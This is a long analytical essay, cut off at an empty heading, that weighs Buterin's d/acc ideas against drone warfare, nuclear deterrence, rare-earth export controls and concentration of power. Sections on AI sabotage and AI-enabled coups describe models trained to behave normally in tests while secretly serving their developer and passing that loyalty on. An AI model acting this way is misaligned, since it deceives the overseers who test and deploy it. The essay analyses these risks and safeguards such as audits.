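Defense used to be far more expensive than attack. A Patriot interceptor missile costs over $3 million, about 85 times as much as the drone it destroys, according to Air Force Times (2026). Ukraine responded with small drones that intercept other drones. Each costs $3,000 to $5,000 and succeeds more than 60% of the time, so bringing down a Shahed drone takes at most about $8,300 worth of interceptors on average. Even with the cost of radar and crews, which this figure excludes, defense had probably become cheaper than attack. By early 2026,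 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, and in February these accounted for 70% of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region, Just Security reported.

The advantage didn't last. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracks launches and interceptions through the year. Russia launched 2,500 drones in a single week in May, Ukraine shot them down at a high rate, and Russian attacks then declined noticeably. But Russia was preparing jet-powered drones, which are harder to intercept. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share Ukraine intercepted fell.

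Ukraine has since reversed much of the decline in its interception rate. It shot down 55% of jet drones in September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*) and was shooting down 80% by early December (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, still called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation". In one week of November, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet drones, while it failed to stop roughly 70 of the slower kind (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

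Stopping a jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026), so Ukraine can keep up only if it has enough of the cheap interceptors. If the captured documents President Zelensky described are genuine, Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

The balance between attack and defense shifted twice in less than a year. The decline after May might be deterrence by denial, but Russia may also have been waiting for its new drones. Either way, better defenses saved many lives but did not persuade Russia to give up.

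### The case for retaliation

A country that can only shoot down incoming weapons leaves the attacker free to choose and build the next ones undisturbed. While Ukraine was improving its interceptors, Russia was putting up new buildings at its drone factory in Alabuga, which expanded by 340 hectares over the year, according to Harasym and colleagues. Ukraine has attacked that site and many others inside Russia. Its drone industry supplies both the interceptors and the drones for these attacks, which a purely defensive programme would have to give up.

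Nobody has built a shield that could stop a large nuclear attack, although the United States tried in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative. Countries with nuclear rivals have relied on the threat of retaliation instead. Stored food and local power would help survivors, but they would do little to deter an attack.

Fear of retaliation may also explain why Germany never used its nerve agents on the battlefield in the Second World War. Churchill publicly warned in 1942 that Britain would respond to a gas attack with gas. But soldiers on both sides carried masks, which made gas less useful, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the threat of punishment and how much from denial.

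### What retaliation needs

Retaliation requires weapons that can reach the attacker, and those weapons fail Buterin's first test because they can also start a war. Nuclear weapons fail his second test too, since a president or a small group usually controls them. Neighbors who see such an arsenal growing can't be sure it is only for retaliation, a problem Jervis described.

Retaliation also depends on the victim being able to identify the attacker. A missile leaves a track that satellites and radar can follow to its launch site, but an engineered plague doesn't, which is one reason Buterin worries about it. Some of the tools he favors may make identification harder. North Korean hackers, for example, used Tornado Cash to hide stolen money.

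Some attackers don't care about punishment, even if they expect to be caught. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was preparing for the end of the world. A hostile AI with copies in many countries might have nothing that anyone could threaten. Only deterrence by denial can work against attackers like these, and air filters and secure computers are good ways to provide it.

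Weapons can also deter by denial. During the Cold War, Switzerland trained most of its young men as soldiers and wired bridges and tunnels with explosives so that it could cut the mountain roads if it was invaded. These preparations would have been of little use for conquering a neighbor. Buterin credits the mountains and clever politics for Swiss independence, but the army also helps explain it, and it fits his two tests fairly well.

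He has a good practical reason for leaving out the rest. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, so a small fund for defensive technology would achieve more almost anywhere else. That justifies omitting deterrence from a list of projects, but an account of what keeps people safe should include it, because several of the scheme's defenses depend on it. For example, a village with its own solar panels is much safer if potential invaders are deterred.

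### When a shield makes war more likely

Missile defense is a harder problem for d/acc because it challenges the idea that more defense is always safer. Suppose country B has 200 single-warhead nuclear missiles, and a surprise attack by country A would destroy 90% of them on the ground. A then builds a shield that stops 90% of the warheads fired at it.

| | Warheads that hit A if B fires first | Warheads that hit A if A fires first |
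|---|---|---|
| Neither country has a shield | 200 | 20 |
| Only A has a shield | 20 | 2 |
| Only A has a shield, and B builds 2,000 missiles | 200 | 20 |
| Both countries have shields | 20 | 18 |

Without a shield, A's leaders know they would lose about 20 cities if they started a war, which is enough to deter almost anyone. With the shield, they would lose two. In a crisis, leaders who thought war was coming anyway might accept that. B's leaders know this too, so they have reason to fire early, while they still have 200 missiles, because waiting might leave them with no way to retaliate.

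B can also build more missiles. With 2,000, it poses the same threat to A as it did before A paid for the shield.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and agreed to leave most of their cities undefended. The United States withdrew in 2002. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to that withdrawal.

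In the last row of the table, B has a shield too. A's surprise attack then destroys only about 9% of B's missiles, and 18 of B's warheads still get through in return, so neither side gains much by going first. Buterin's preference for open designs that anyone can copy would lead toward this outcome. Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned shield with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, saying that the Americans wouldn't even share their dairy equipment. Even with a sincere offer, one side would probably finish its shield first, and the years before the other side finished would be dangerous.

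Matt Clifford of Entrepreneur First was more enthusiastic about missile defense. He may be right when the threat is a single missile from a country that has very few, since a small shield might stop it. But a larger rival could see the same interceptors as the start of a shield against its own arsenal.

Most d/acc tools don't undermine deterrence. No country prevents war by threatening to spread influenza, so cleaning the air in offices doesn't weaken any country's deterrent. Ukraine's interceptor drones don't weaken Russia's nuclear forces either. The dangerous technologies are those that interfere with retaliation, and some of them look harmless. For instance, a network of ocean sensors might expose the submarines that a country relies on to survive a first strike.

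### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts deterrence at the center of its plan for defending against AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Unlike Buterin, who sorts defenses by kind of technology, the paper sorts them mainly by whom a government has to deal with. Deterrence is for rival states. Nonproliferation keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding trained model files and building safeguards into the models. Competitiveness keeps a country strong through measures such as making its own chips and drones.

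Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rival states would fear any country that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The country might succeed and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI. Its rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait to find out.

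A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a datacenter's power or cooling, missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists because sabotage is much easier than protection. A datacenter deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

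MAIM is closer to denial than to punishment, since the sabotage mainly stops the rival from getting what it wants. But it achieves denial by attacking, which no d/acc tool can do. Under nuclear deterrence, a country can avoid retaliation by not firing, and everyone can see a launch. Under MAIM, rivals could attack a country because they misjudged a model it was training. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that rivals can't observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, remote sites for datacenters and a clearly communicated order of escalation, which would help if governments agreed to them.

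*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is a more sympathetic critique. It prefers deterrence to a race because mutual threats slow both sides down. But it warns of military escalation, and expects deterrence only to delay advanced AI. It also points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

That last objection puts MAIM in direct conflict with cyberdefense. Buterin wants computers that nobody can break into, which would weaken MAIM because it works best if rivals can hack each other's datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying datacenters, modeled on the 1972 treaty. Yet they also want AI companies to protect their models from thieves, and it is hard to see how a company could keep out terrorists while letting in Chinese or American spies. If verified software becomes as good as Buterin hopes,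 it could block the mildest forms of sabotage and leave states with the most violent ones.

Buterin agrees with Hendrycks's group that no country should race for permanent dominance. He objects to such a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and would rather have countries cooperate on limits that apply equally to everyone.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Equal limits are hard to negotiate, as governments found in Geneva in November 2026, when they discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks took place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any of them can block a decision.

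*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. By 2:00 on the last morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by 3:30. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States.

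The drone war helps explain why autonomous weapons are hard to regulate. An interceptor chasing a jet drone leaves little time for a human decision, and warships have long carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. A government might want such autonomy for defense even if it opposed machines that hunt people. But software that recognizes a drone and steers toward it is not very different from software that does the same with a truck. Rules based on the target, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people, may therefore be more practical than a ban on the technology.

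Løvold thinks supporters will now have to seek a treaty elsewhere, without waiting for Russia and the United States. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined their ban. A landmine is one of the purest weapons of denial because it can't seize territory, but it can kill a farmer decades after the war ends. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they wanted mines for their borders with Russia and its ally Belarus.

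## Economic security

A government can also hurt another country without weapons, by refusing to sell it something it needs. Economic security can mean protection against this, or it can mean that a household could lose its wages and still pay the rent. A country can have the first kind without the second, since its warehouses may be full while many of its people can't afford what is in them.

Buterin's scheme has no economic domain, and he divides economic topics among the others. Supply chains come under physical resilience. Cryptocurrency comes under cyberdefense, as does his warning about "weaponized interdependence", a term from political science. Solar power and batteries appear at both ends of the "survive vs thrive" axis. Household income doesn't appear anywhere on the chart.

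### Hubs as weapons

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how ordinary business decisions can give a government power over other countries. Suppose 200 banks want to send each other payments. They need 19,900 arrangements (200 × 199 ÷ 2) if every pair makes its own, but only 200 if they all connect to one central service. A new bank will join that service because every bank it wants to pay is already there. A rival service would have to persuade many banks to move at once, so the hub tends to last even if its users dislike it.

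SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks, is one of Farrell and Newman's two main cases. A government with authority over such a hub can use it to watch people, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard can see every cell. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. A government can also shut people out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran had great trouble getting paid for its oil.

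To control a hub, a government needs to have it on its territory and also needs laws and agencies that let it give the orders. In Farrell and Newman's other case, the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

Buterin uses the term a little differently from Farrell and Newman. He writes about the operators of choke points using their power, and suspects that someone was already doing this to the blockchain industry. In Farrell and Newman's account, governments use that power, often by giving orders to operators who would prefer to stay out of politics.

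### China's limits on rare earths

For years the United States controlled most of the economic hubs that a country can use to pressure others. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the United States now faces the same methods itself. China's limits on rare earths are the clearest example.

Rare earths are 17 metals, fairly common in the ground but hard to separate because they are so chemically similar. Four of them go into the strong permanent magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The figures below come from *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly rich countries that dates from the 1970s oil crisis.

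| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of non-Chinese demand in 2035 that existing sites elsewhere could meet, with planned expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% |
| Refining | 91% | 25% |
| Making magnets | 94% | Well below 20% |

China's hold is therefore strongest on the factories that process what is mined. In April 2025, days after new American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Exports were still allowed, but the licensing system was slow and opaque, and China's magnet exports halved that month, according to The Jakarta Post's *Global alarm rises as China's critical mineral export curbs take hold* (2025). Some carmakers had to pause production. Beijing also gains information from the licences, because applicants must explain who will use the magnets and for what.

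Buyers looked for ways around the rules. Many magnet makers began replacing the restricted metals with holmium, which was not on the list. Batteries International reported that some manufacturers considered importing finished parts with the magnets already inside, which the April rules did not cover. In October, China announced new rules that covered both workarounds. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) explains that they added holmium and four other metals, and extended to parts and components. They would also have applied to goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for more than 0.1% of the value.

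China suspended the October rules a month later, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. In November 2026 it extended the pause, but only to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China has also paused a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2026). The April licences still apply.

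Japan had more warning than other countries, because China had briefly cut its supply of rare earths in 2010. Japanese industry and government then worked together to reduce the country's use of them by 30%, according to the IEA. Using less makes a stockpile last longer, but a country still needs a supplier. In January 2026, after a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses. Reuters later found that Japan's supplies of rare earths and gallium had fallen to "near zero", according to Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026).

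### Whether d/acc's remedies would have helped

Governments have chosen local production as the remedy, but on a far larger scale than Buterin's villages. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy 15% of MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine. Fortune (2025) reported that the company plans to expand its magnet production tenfold, but not until 2028. New mines take about eight years on average. Refining also leaves radioactive waste, because many of the ores contain uranium or thorium, so it isn't suitable for home workshops. The IEA thinks no single country can build the whole supply chain alone. The MP Materials deal also made the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder, which is hard to reconcile with Buterin's wish to avoid giving central authorities more power.

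Even the household battery, one of Buterin's favorite tools, depends on Chinese supplies. China makes at least 95% of some key materials for the type of battery that most energy storage uses, and the October rules covered those materials too. Batteries still have a great advantage over imported gas, because the ones people already own keep working for years after a foreign supplier stops selling them, whereas heating fails within weeks or months of a gas cutoff.

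Open designs would have helped somewhat. The IEA lists gaps in what companies outside China know, including data on how the metals separate and the practical knowledge to make magnets that meet industrial standards. An export rule can't take back published data. But few companies outside China make the machinery, and orders can take years. A published design would help more if it removed the need for the metals. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors use copper coils instead of permanent magnets.

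Decentralized payments would not have helped the carmakers, who had money and banks willing to send it. They could help people whom banks have shut out, as SWIFT shut out Iran, though most governments have good reason to exclude some of those people. Decentralized payments can also come to depend on a central company again. Many people who pay in cryptocurrency use tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars, since a factory can't easily plan around a currency that may lose a tenth of its value in a day. In 2022, when the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, Circle, one such company, froze its tokens at the listed addresses. A currency with no issuer can't be frozen this way, but its price is unstable.

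### What self-sufficiency costs

The cost is modest for one small industry. The Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its main product, a mixture of neodymium and praseodymium. That was over $40 more than the Chinese benchmark price at the time, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). If the market price is below that guarantee, the government pays the difference, as the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* explains. An electric car contains roughly half a kilogram of these metals, so it would cost about $20 more if buyers rather than taxpayers paid the difference.

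The IEA estimates that building enough mines, refineries and magnet plants to meet demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. It also estimates that full Chinese controls would put $6.5 trillion worth of goods at risk each year. If the new plants completely prevented one year of such losses, the investment would break even if the chance of such a year over the decade were about 1% (60 ÷ 6,500). This calculation overstates the benefit, because factories would delay some of those sales rather than lose them. If the real loss were a tenth as large, the break-even chance would be about 9%, which still seems plausible after 2025.

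The same reasoning doesn't justify making everything at home. In December 1807, President Jefferson stopped American ships from trading abroad. The ban lasted more than a year, and the economist Douglas Irwin estimated that it cost the country about 5% of its national income. Small countries usually lose more when they give up trade, because they can't make as many things efficiently. Trade would also be vital after a failed harvest, according to the famine models.

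Self-sufficiency can reduce security by putting all the risk in one place. The United States made nearly all of its own infant formula in 2022, when contamination fears closed a single factory in Michigan. Shops ran out, and the government flew in formula from Europe.

Stockpiles are a cheaper defense against short interruptions. The IEA estimates a net operating cost of about $200 million for a stockpile covering a year of rare earth imports for every country that depends on China. The shortage in the spring of 2025 lasted only a few months, so such a stockpile could have kept the car factories open. It would run out before a new mine opened, but it would give a government time to find substitutes, repair old supply lines or negotiate without having to accept the first offer.

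### Trade as a reason not to fight

Some political scientists would worry less about dependence. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argue that dependence usually runs in both directions, and that networks have several hubs whose advantages shrink over time. Nye adds that countries with entangled economies are less likely to attack each other because an attack would also damage the attacker. In the deterrence calculation, lost trade adds to *C*, the attacker's cost. Farrell and Newman reply that the important networks have become more centralized, so one side may have much less to lose than the other.

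In the 2025 dispute, China limited exports of magnets, and the United States restricted sales of chip-design software and aircraft parts to China for several weeks. Each government then relaxed some of its limits. Their dependence on each other did not prevent the dispute, but it probably made both more willing to stop.

Countries that trade more with each other tend to fight less, but that is partly because people avoid investing where they expect a war. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two countries went to war the next year. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the risk of war depends on whether leaders expect trade to continue. By this account, a chokepoint is most dangerous when a country uses it to cut off trade. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans stopped selling it in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked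 Pearl Harbor that December.

Russia's domestic card payment system complicates Buterin's view that tools for living without long supply chains carry little risk of helping an attacker. Russia built the system after 2014, and it kept Russians' cards working in local shops when Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022. The system harmed nobody directly, but it slightly reduced the economic damage Russia suffered for invading Ukraine.

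Buterin wants countries to keep trading. He writes that easy voluntary trade combined with difficult invasion "seems ideal for human flourishing", and gives Switzerland and the island states as examples. Switzerland is a good model because it imports about half of its food and requires importers to keep months of basic supplies in reserve. Buterin also dislikes export controls on AI hardware, which he says have a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy. But he doesn't say how a country should choose between buying from a cheap foreign hub and paying more for a safer supplier, which is what most economic security policy is about.

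### Household income

The d/acc essays offer much less to a family that loses its wages. Buterin wants AI to be a tool that people direct, "mecha suits for the human mind". He approvingly mentions the economist Daron Acemoglu, who favors machines that make workers more useful over machines that replace them. Such tools may protect some jobs, but if one lets an accountant do the work of five, the other four will keep their jobs only if customers want much more accounting.

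Buterin discusses in detail only the incomes of people who write open-source software and do similar work for the public. His 2025 essay describes "deep funding", in which jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend the answers to all the other projects, and the results determine how the money is divided. He wants good developers to be able to afford to keep doing this work. Neither essay discusses unemployment insurance, a basic income or any other support for people whose work nobody needs anymore.

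The gap is odd because a layoff fits Buterin's broad definition of an attack fairly well, and he says that freedom includes having the "knowledge and resources" to shape one's own life. Most of his tools also cost money. A home battery costs thousands of dollars, and in a 2024 Federal Reserve survey, only 63% of American adults said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent.

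Buterin's argument about protectors also applies here. Someone with no savings and no job may have to accept whatever terms an employer, a relative or a government offers. A payment that everyone receives under a simple rule would still need funding, but it would leave officials less room to demand obedience in return. The zero-knowledge proofs Buterin likes could prevent people from claiming it twice while keeping their identities private.

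Unemployment insurance becomes harder to fund as more people lose their jobs. If one worker in 20 is unemployed, the other 19 can replace 60% of her wages by giving up about 3% of their own (60 ÷ 19). If machines put half of all workers out of work, the other half would have to give up 60% of their wages to provide the same benefit. Long before that, a government would need to tax the owners of the machines, and household incomes would depend on whether it was strong enough to do so.

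## Concentration of power

A government strong enough to tax the owners of the machines is also strong enough to mistreat its citizens, while owners too strong to tax are themselves a danger. Buterin fears both outcomes. He uses the second of his two tests to check for concentrated power in every domain, rather than giving it a domain of its own.

The test leads him to prefer a vaccine that any factory may copy in biodefense, and notes approved by a crowd rather than a ministry in information defense. These tools protect people from threats other than concentrated power, such as viruses or scammers, and the test requires only that they don't strengthen a central authority in the process. A fund could therefore apply the test perfectly without paying for anything that would help remove a president who refuses to leave office.

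Buterin described that kind of danger in 2023. He quoted a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", which means even a despot can't watch everyone. AI could remove this limit. OpenAI was already serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar technology would let a five-person board control a whole country. He also argued that people who could refuse orders had prevented nuclear wars and allowed the Berlin Wall to open, while robots might never refuse. In his example, a dictator gets drunk at 10 p.m., gets angry at people on Twitter at 11, and has a robot army across the border before midnight.

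The tools in the four domains offer limited help against concentrated power. Encryption can hide a dissident's messages from her government, but the police can still arrest her and demand the password. A more secure phone won't free her from a social network she dislikes if all her friends use it. An AI developer is even harder to guard against, because it may supply the defenses. In Buterin's story about 2042, the AI assistant runs on its owner's device with open-source software. That would stop a company from reading the owner's data, but if someone had trained the model to favor the company, the owner could use it for years without noticing.

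### The castle objection

Medieval Europe is an awkward case for Buterin's claim that easy defense protects freedom, because castles made it easy for rulers to defend themselves against the people they ruled. In 1294, during a Welsh revolt against Edward I of England, 37 men reportedly held Harlech Castle against a siege. Castles like this let a few soldiers control a much larger hostile population.

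During the English civil war of the 1130s and 1140s, castles also spread power from the king to many barons, and villagers were worse off. Barons built castles without the king's permission and, a monk at Peterborough wrote, filled them with "devils and evil men", who tortured villagers for their money. The next king, Henry II, had many of these castles pulled down.

In 2025, Buterin rejected this model, writing that he wanted defense "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". But his tests don't clearly exclude it. A castle is much better for protecting its owner than for attacking anyone far away, so it does fairly well on the first test. It also takes power away from the king, so it passes the second. Buterin elsewhere objects to power in the hands of "a singular elite", but that may not exclude feudalism either, since power was split among hundreds of barons.

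Mountains differ from castles mainly in whom they protect. A mountain shelters both the shepherd and the mayor, and neither can lock the other out. A castle costs far more than a village can afford, and its owner decides who may enter. Buterin could exclude castles by also asking whether ordinary people can get the defense for themselves and whether it protects its owner from the people he controls. Ordinary people can get air filters, which give a ruler little protection from his subjects. A hardened phone is affordable, but the secret police can use one too. An AI company's datacenter that no outsider can get into is much like a castle, and better cyberdefense would protect it further.

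### "Balance of Power"

Buterin came closest to filling this gap in December 2025 with the essay *Balance of Power*. He wrote that people need government, business and large popular movements, but fear each when it becomes too strong. He calls a popular movement that has gone bad the mob, and contrasts it with a civil society made up of many independent groups. He wants all three to remain useful without any of them dominating.

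Buterin's main explanation for why power concentrates is economies of scale. If one company is twice the size of another and grows by 15% a year while the smaller one grows by 10%, it will be almost five times as large after 20 years and about 18 times as large after 50. This used to happen more slowly because large organisations were clumsy and their knowledge leaked out as workers changed jobs and rivals took products apart. If the smaller company can copy enough to grow by 14% a year, the larger one will be only about three times its size after 50 years. Buterin thinks that automation is making large organisations less clumsy, and that companies can now let people use software without letting them study or change it.

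He therefore wants governments to force knowledge to spread. His examples include the European rule requiring phones to use a common charging socket, and the American ban on contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor, though a court struck down the ban before it took effect. He also suggests taxing products more heavily the more proprietary they are, with no tax if the company shares the technology. Earlier that year, Buterin had proposed a similar bargain for AI, in which a company that keeps control of what it builds would have to use, say, 20% of that control for public purposes.

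Another remedy is adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for connecting a new product to an existing one without its maker's permission. An independent app could show someone her friends' posts from a social network, in the order she prefers and without the parts she dislikes. She would keep her friends, and the app would take away much of the company's control over what she sees, which a secure phone could not do.

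Both remedies depend on the government, which is one of the three forces Buterin wants to restrain. It has to write the rules that spread knowledge, and it has to let people connect without permission. American copyright law, for example, restricts breaking digital locks even when nobody intends to copy anything.

Adversarial interoperability can also conflict with cyberdefense, because a tool that protects users from hackers can also protect a company from competitors. For example, the secure chip in a phone can prove to a remote server that the phone is running approved software. Some banking apps use such checks to reject GrapheneOS, although it is one of the most secure systems available. A social network could reject independent apps in the same way.

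Buterin also wants projects to plan how to avoid becoming too powerful, just as they plan how to make money. He gives the example of Lido, which manages about a quarter of the ether pledged to help secure Ethereum. He thinks people worry less about Lido than they would about an ordinary company with the same share, because many separate operators run Lido's computers and its depositors can block some decisions.

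Ethereum provides some evidence that deliberate effort can spread power. By 2023, the share of the network running the most popular program had fallen from above 70% to under 45%, which Buterin attributed to coordinated action rather than the market. But he doubted that this would work with superintelligent AI, because an AI that can improve itself might quickly get so far ahead that no person could restore the balance.

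### Whether a careful company should seek a lead

Some people who worry about AI want the most careful company to be well ahead of everyone else. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander defended a version of this view in *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the position that worried companies and employees should stop building advanced AI even if others continue.

Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* before disputing it. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to preserve Plan C, in which companies that care about safety stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. He argues that if those companies stop, less careful ones will be ahead when it matters most.

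Alexander could be right even if campaigning for companies to stop makes a worldwide pause more likely. Suppose a pause has a 15% chance of happening, and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 50% without one. The overall chance of survival is then 56%. If the campaign raises the chance of a pause to 20% but lowers survival without one to 45%, the overall chance falls to 54%. If it lowers survival without a pause only to 48%, the overall chance rises to 56.4%. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much the campaign harms Plan C, which nobody has measured. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C matters but expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable versions of SURA would help it.

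In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin objects on moral grounds. Alexander had earlier called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's. Buterin thinks racing for a lead is also symmetric, because any company can convince itself that it is the good one and race for that reason. He finds Alexander far more thoughtful than an American technology entrepreneur whose post about the race is openly domineering, but he considers Plan C and the entrepreneur's plan "basically the exact same thing" in practice.

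Buterin also suspects that in a typical conflict both sides have good reason to believe they are right. If so, a rule that lets people seek dominance when they believe they are right lets nearly everyone seek it. He criticizes what he sees as a shift in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles from seeking large coalitions to favoring small ones. He has only "medium confidence" in his views and thinks anyone more certain about the future is crazy.

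This is a strong argument against racing as a rule for everyone, but it doesn't fully address Alexander's concern, which is what a careful company should do when its rivals are already racing. The company's restraint won't necessarily make them stop, and if it drops out, a less careful company may gain the same dangerous lead.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a middle option between the two positions. A company would stop its own work on more capable AI, move the staff to safety research and products, and start again if nobody else paused. That would limit how far the company could fall behind, though Irving admits that companies are not used to making promises that depend on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

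Plan C may also fail because the lead is too short. CA23 (2026, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*) defends parts of what Anthropic seems to be doing, but expects the company to have less than a month to spend on making its most advanced AI safe, a problem that researchers have worked on for years. A much longer lead would give researchers a better chance, but also give whoever ran the company more power over everyone else.

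### How AI could help a few people seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. It describes three ways in which AI more capable than top human experts would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

One way AI could help people seize power is by replacing those who might refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups* explains that even dictators depend on others, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within days after the troops refused to carry out an attack that machines built to obey only the coup's leaders would have carried out.

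None of the four domains can replace those soldiers' refusal. Physical resilience might help a little, since strikers with their own food and electricity can hold out longer, but a strike won't hurt a ruler whose machines do the work. Cyberdefense might even help the ruler by stopping his opponents from hacking his robots.

An AI could also have a secret loyalty. Its developer might train it to behave normally in tests but to serve the developer in an attempt to take power. The army could then install the system without knowing whom it would obey. If the AI helps to train later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

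Cyberdefense can block part of this route. A company that restricts and records every change to its models might catch a dishonest engineer, but not a chief executive who can approve the change himself. Formal verification can prove that a computer runs a model correctly, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a large model has no hidden loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. For example, an army could buy from three suppliers and act only when at least two of the systems agree. If each supplier independently has a 10% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its system, the chance that at least two have done so is 2.8%. The danger may be lower than that, since two disloyal systems might serve different people. But the protection would mostly disappear if all three suppliers had built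 on the same corrupted model.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives might be the only people with AI that far exceeds human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The four domains are most useful here because they include defenses against hacking and against some kinds of persuasion and weapons. None of them covers strategic planning, such as choosing which generals to bribe.

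Davidson and colleagues would reduce the danger by sharing the most advanced systems with several groups, which is close to Buterin's idea of spreading knowledge. Plan C requires nearly the opposite, because the leading company would have the exclusive access they warn about until it released its AI. Everyone else would have to trust that the company was using the AI only for safety research.

### Gradual disempowerment

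People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, even if everyone keeps the right to vote.

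Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison. A government funded by oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one funded by their taxes. Political scientists have found that countries dependent on oil revenue tend to be less democratic, though they disagree about how much of this is due to oil. A government funded by taxes from a few AI companies might care more about those companies than about voters.

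Losses in one area can cause losses in another. A company that employs few people can spend its profits lobbying for laws that favor its use of machines. Those laws might let it replace more workers, who would then have less money to support parties or newspapers of their own. Voters could still object, but they would be relying on machines for news and advice when deciding whether to.

None of the four domains blocks this process, because it doesn't require an attack. A manager who replaces a worker with a cheaper machine is doing her job. Community Notes might correct false claims about the change, and pol.is might help people agree on a response, but neither gives people a way to make a company or government act on their views.

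Buterin described much the same pressure in 2023. He expected that societies where people step back from control would outcompete those where people insist on staying in charge. He wanted people to work more closely with AI, giving feedback at each step and eventually using brain-computer interfaces. This might help as long as the person contributes something useful. If she only slows the machine down, her employer will have the same reason to remove her as before.

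### Open-weight models

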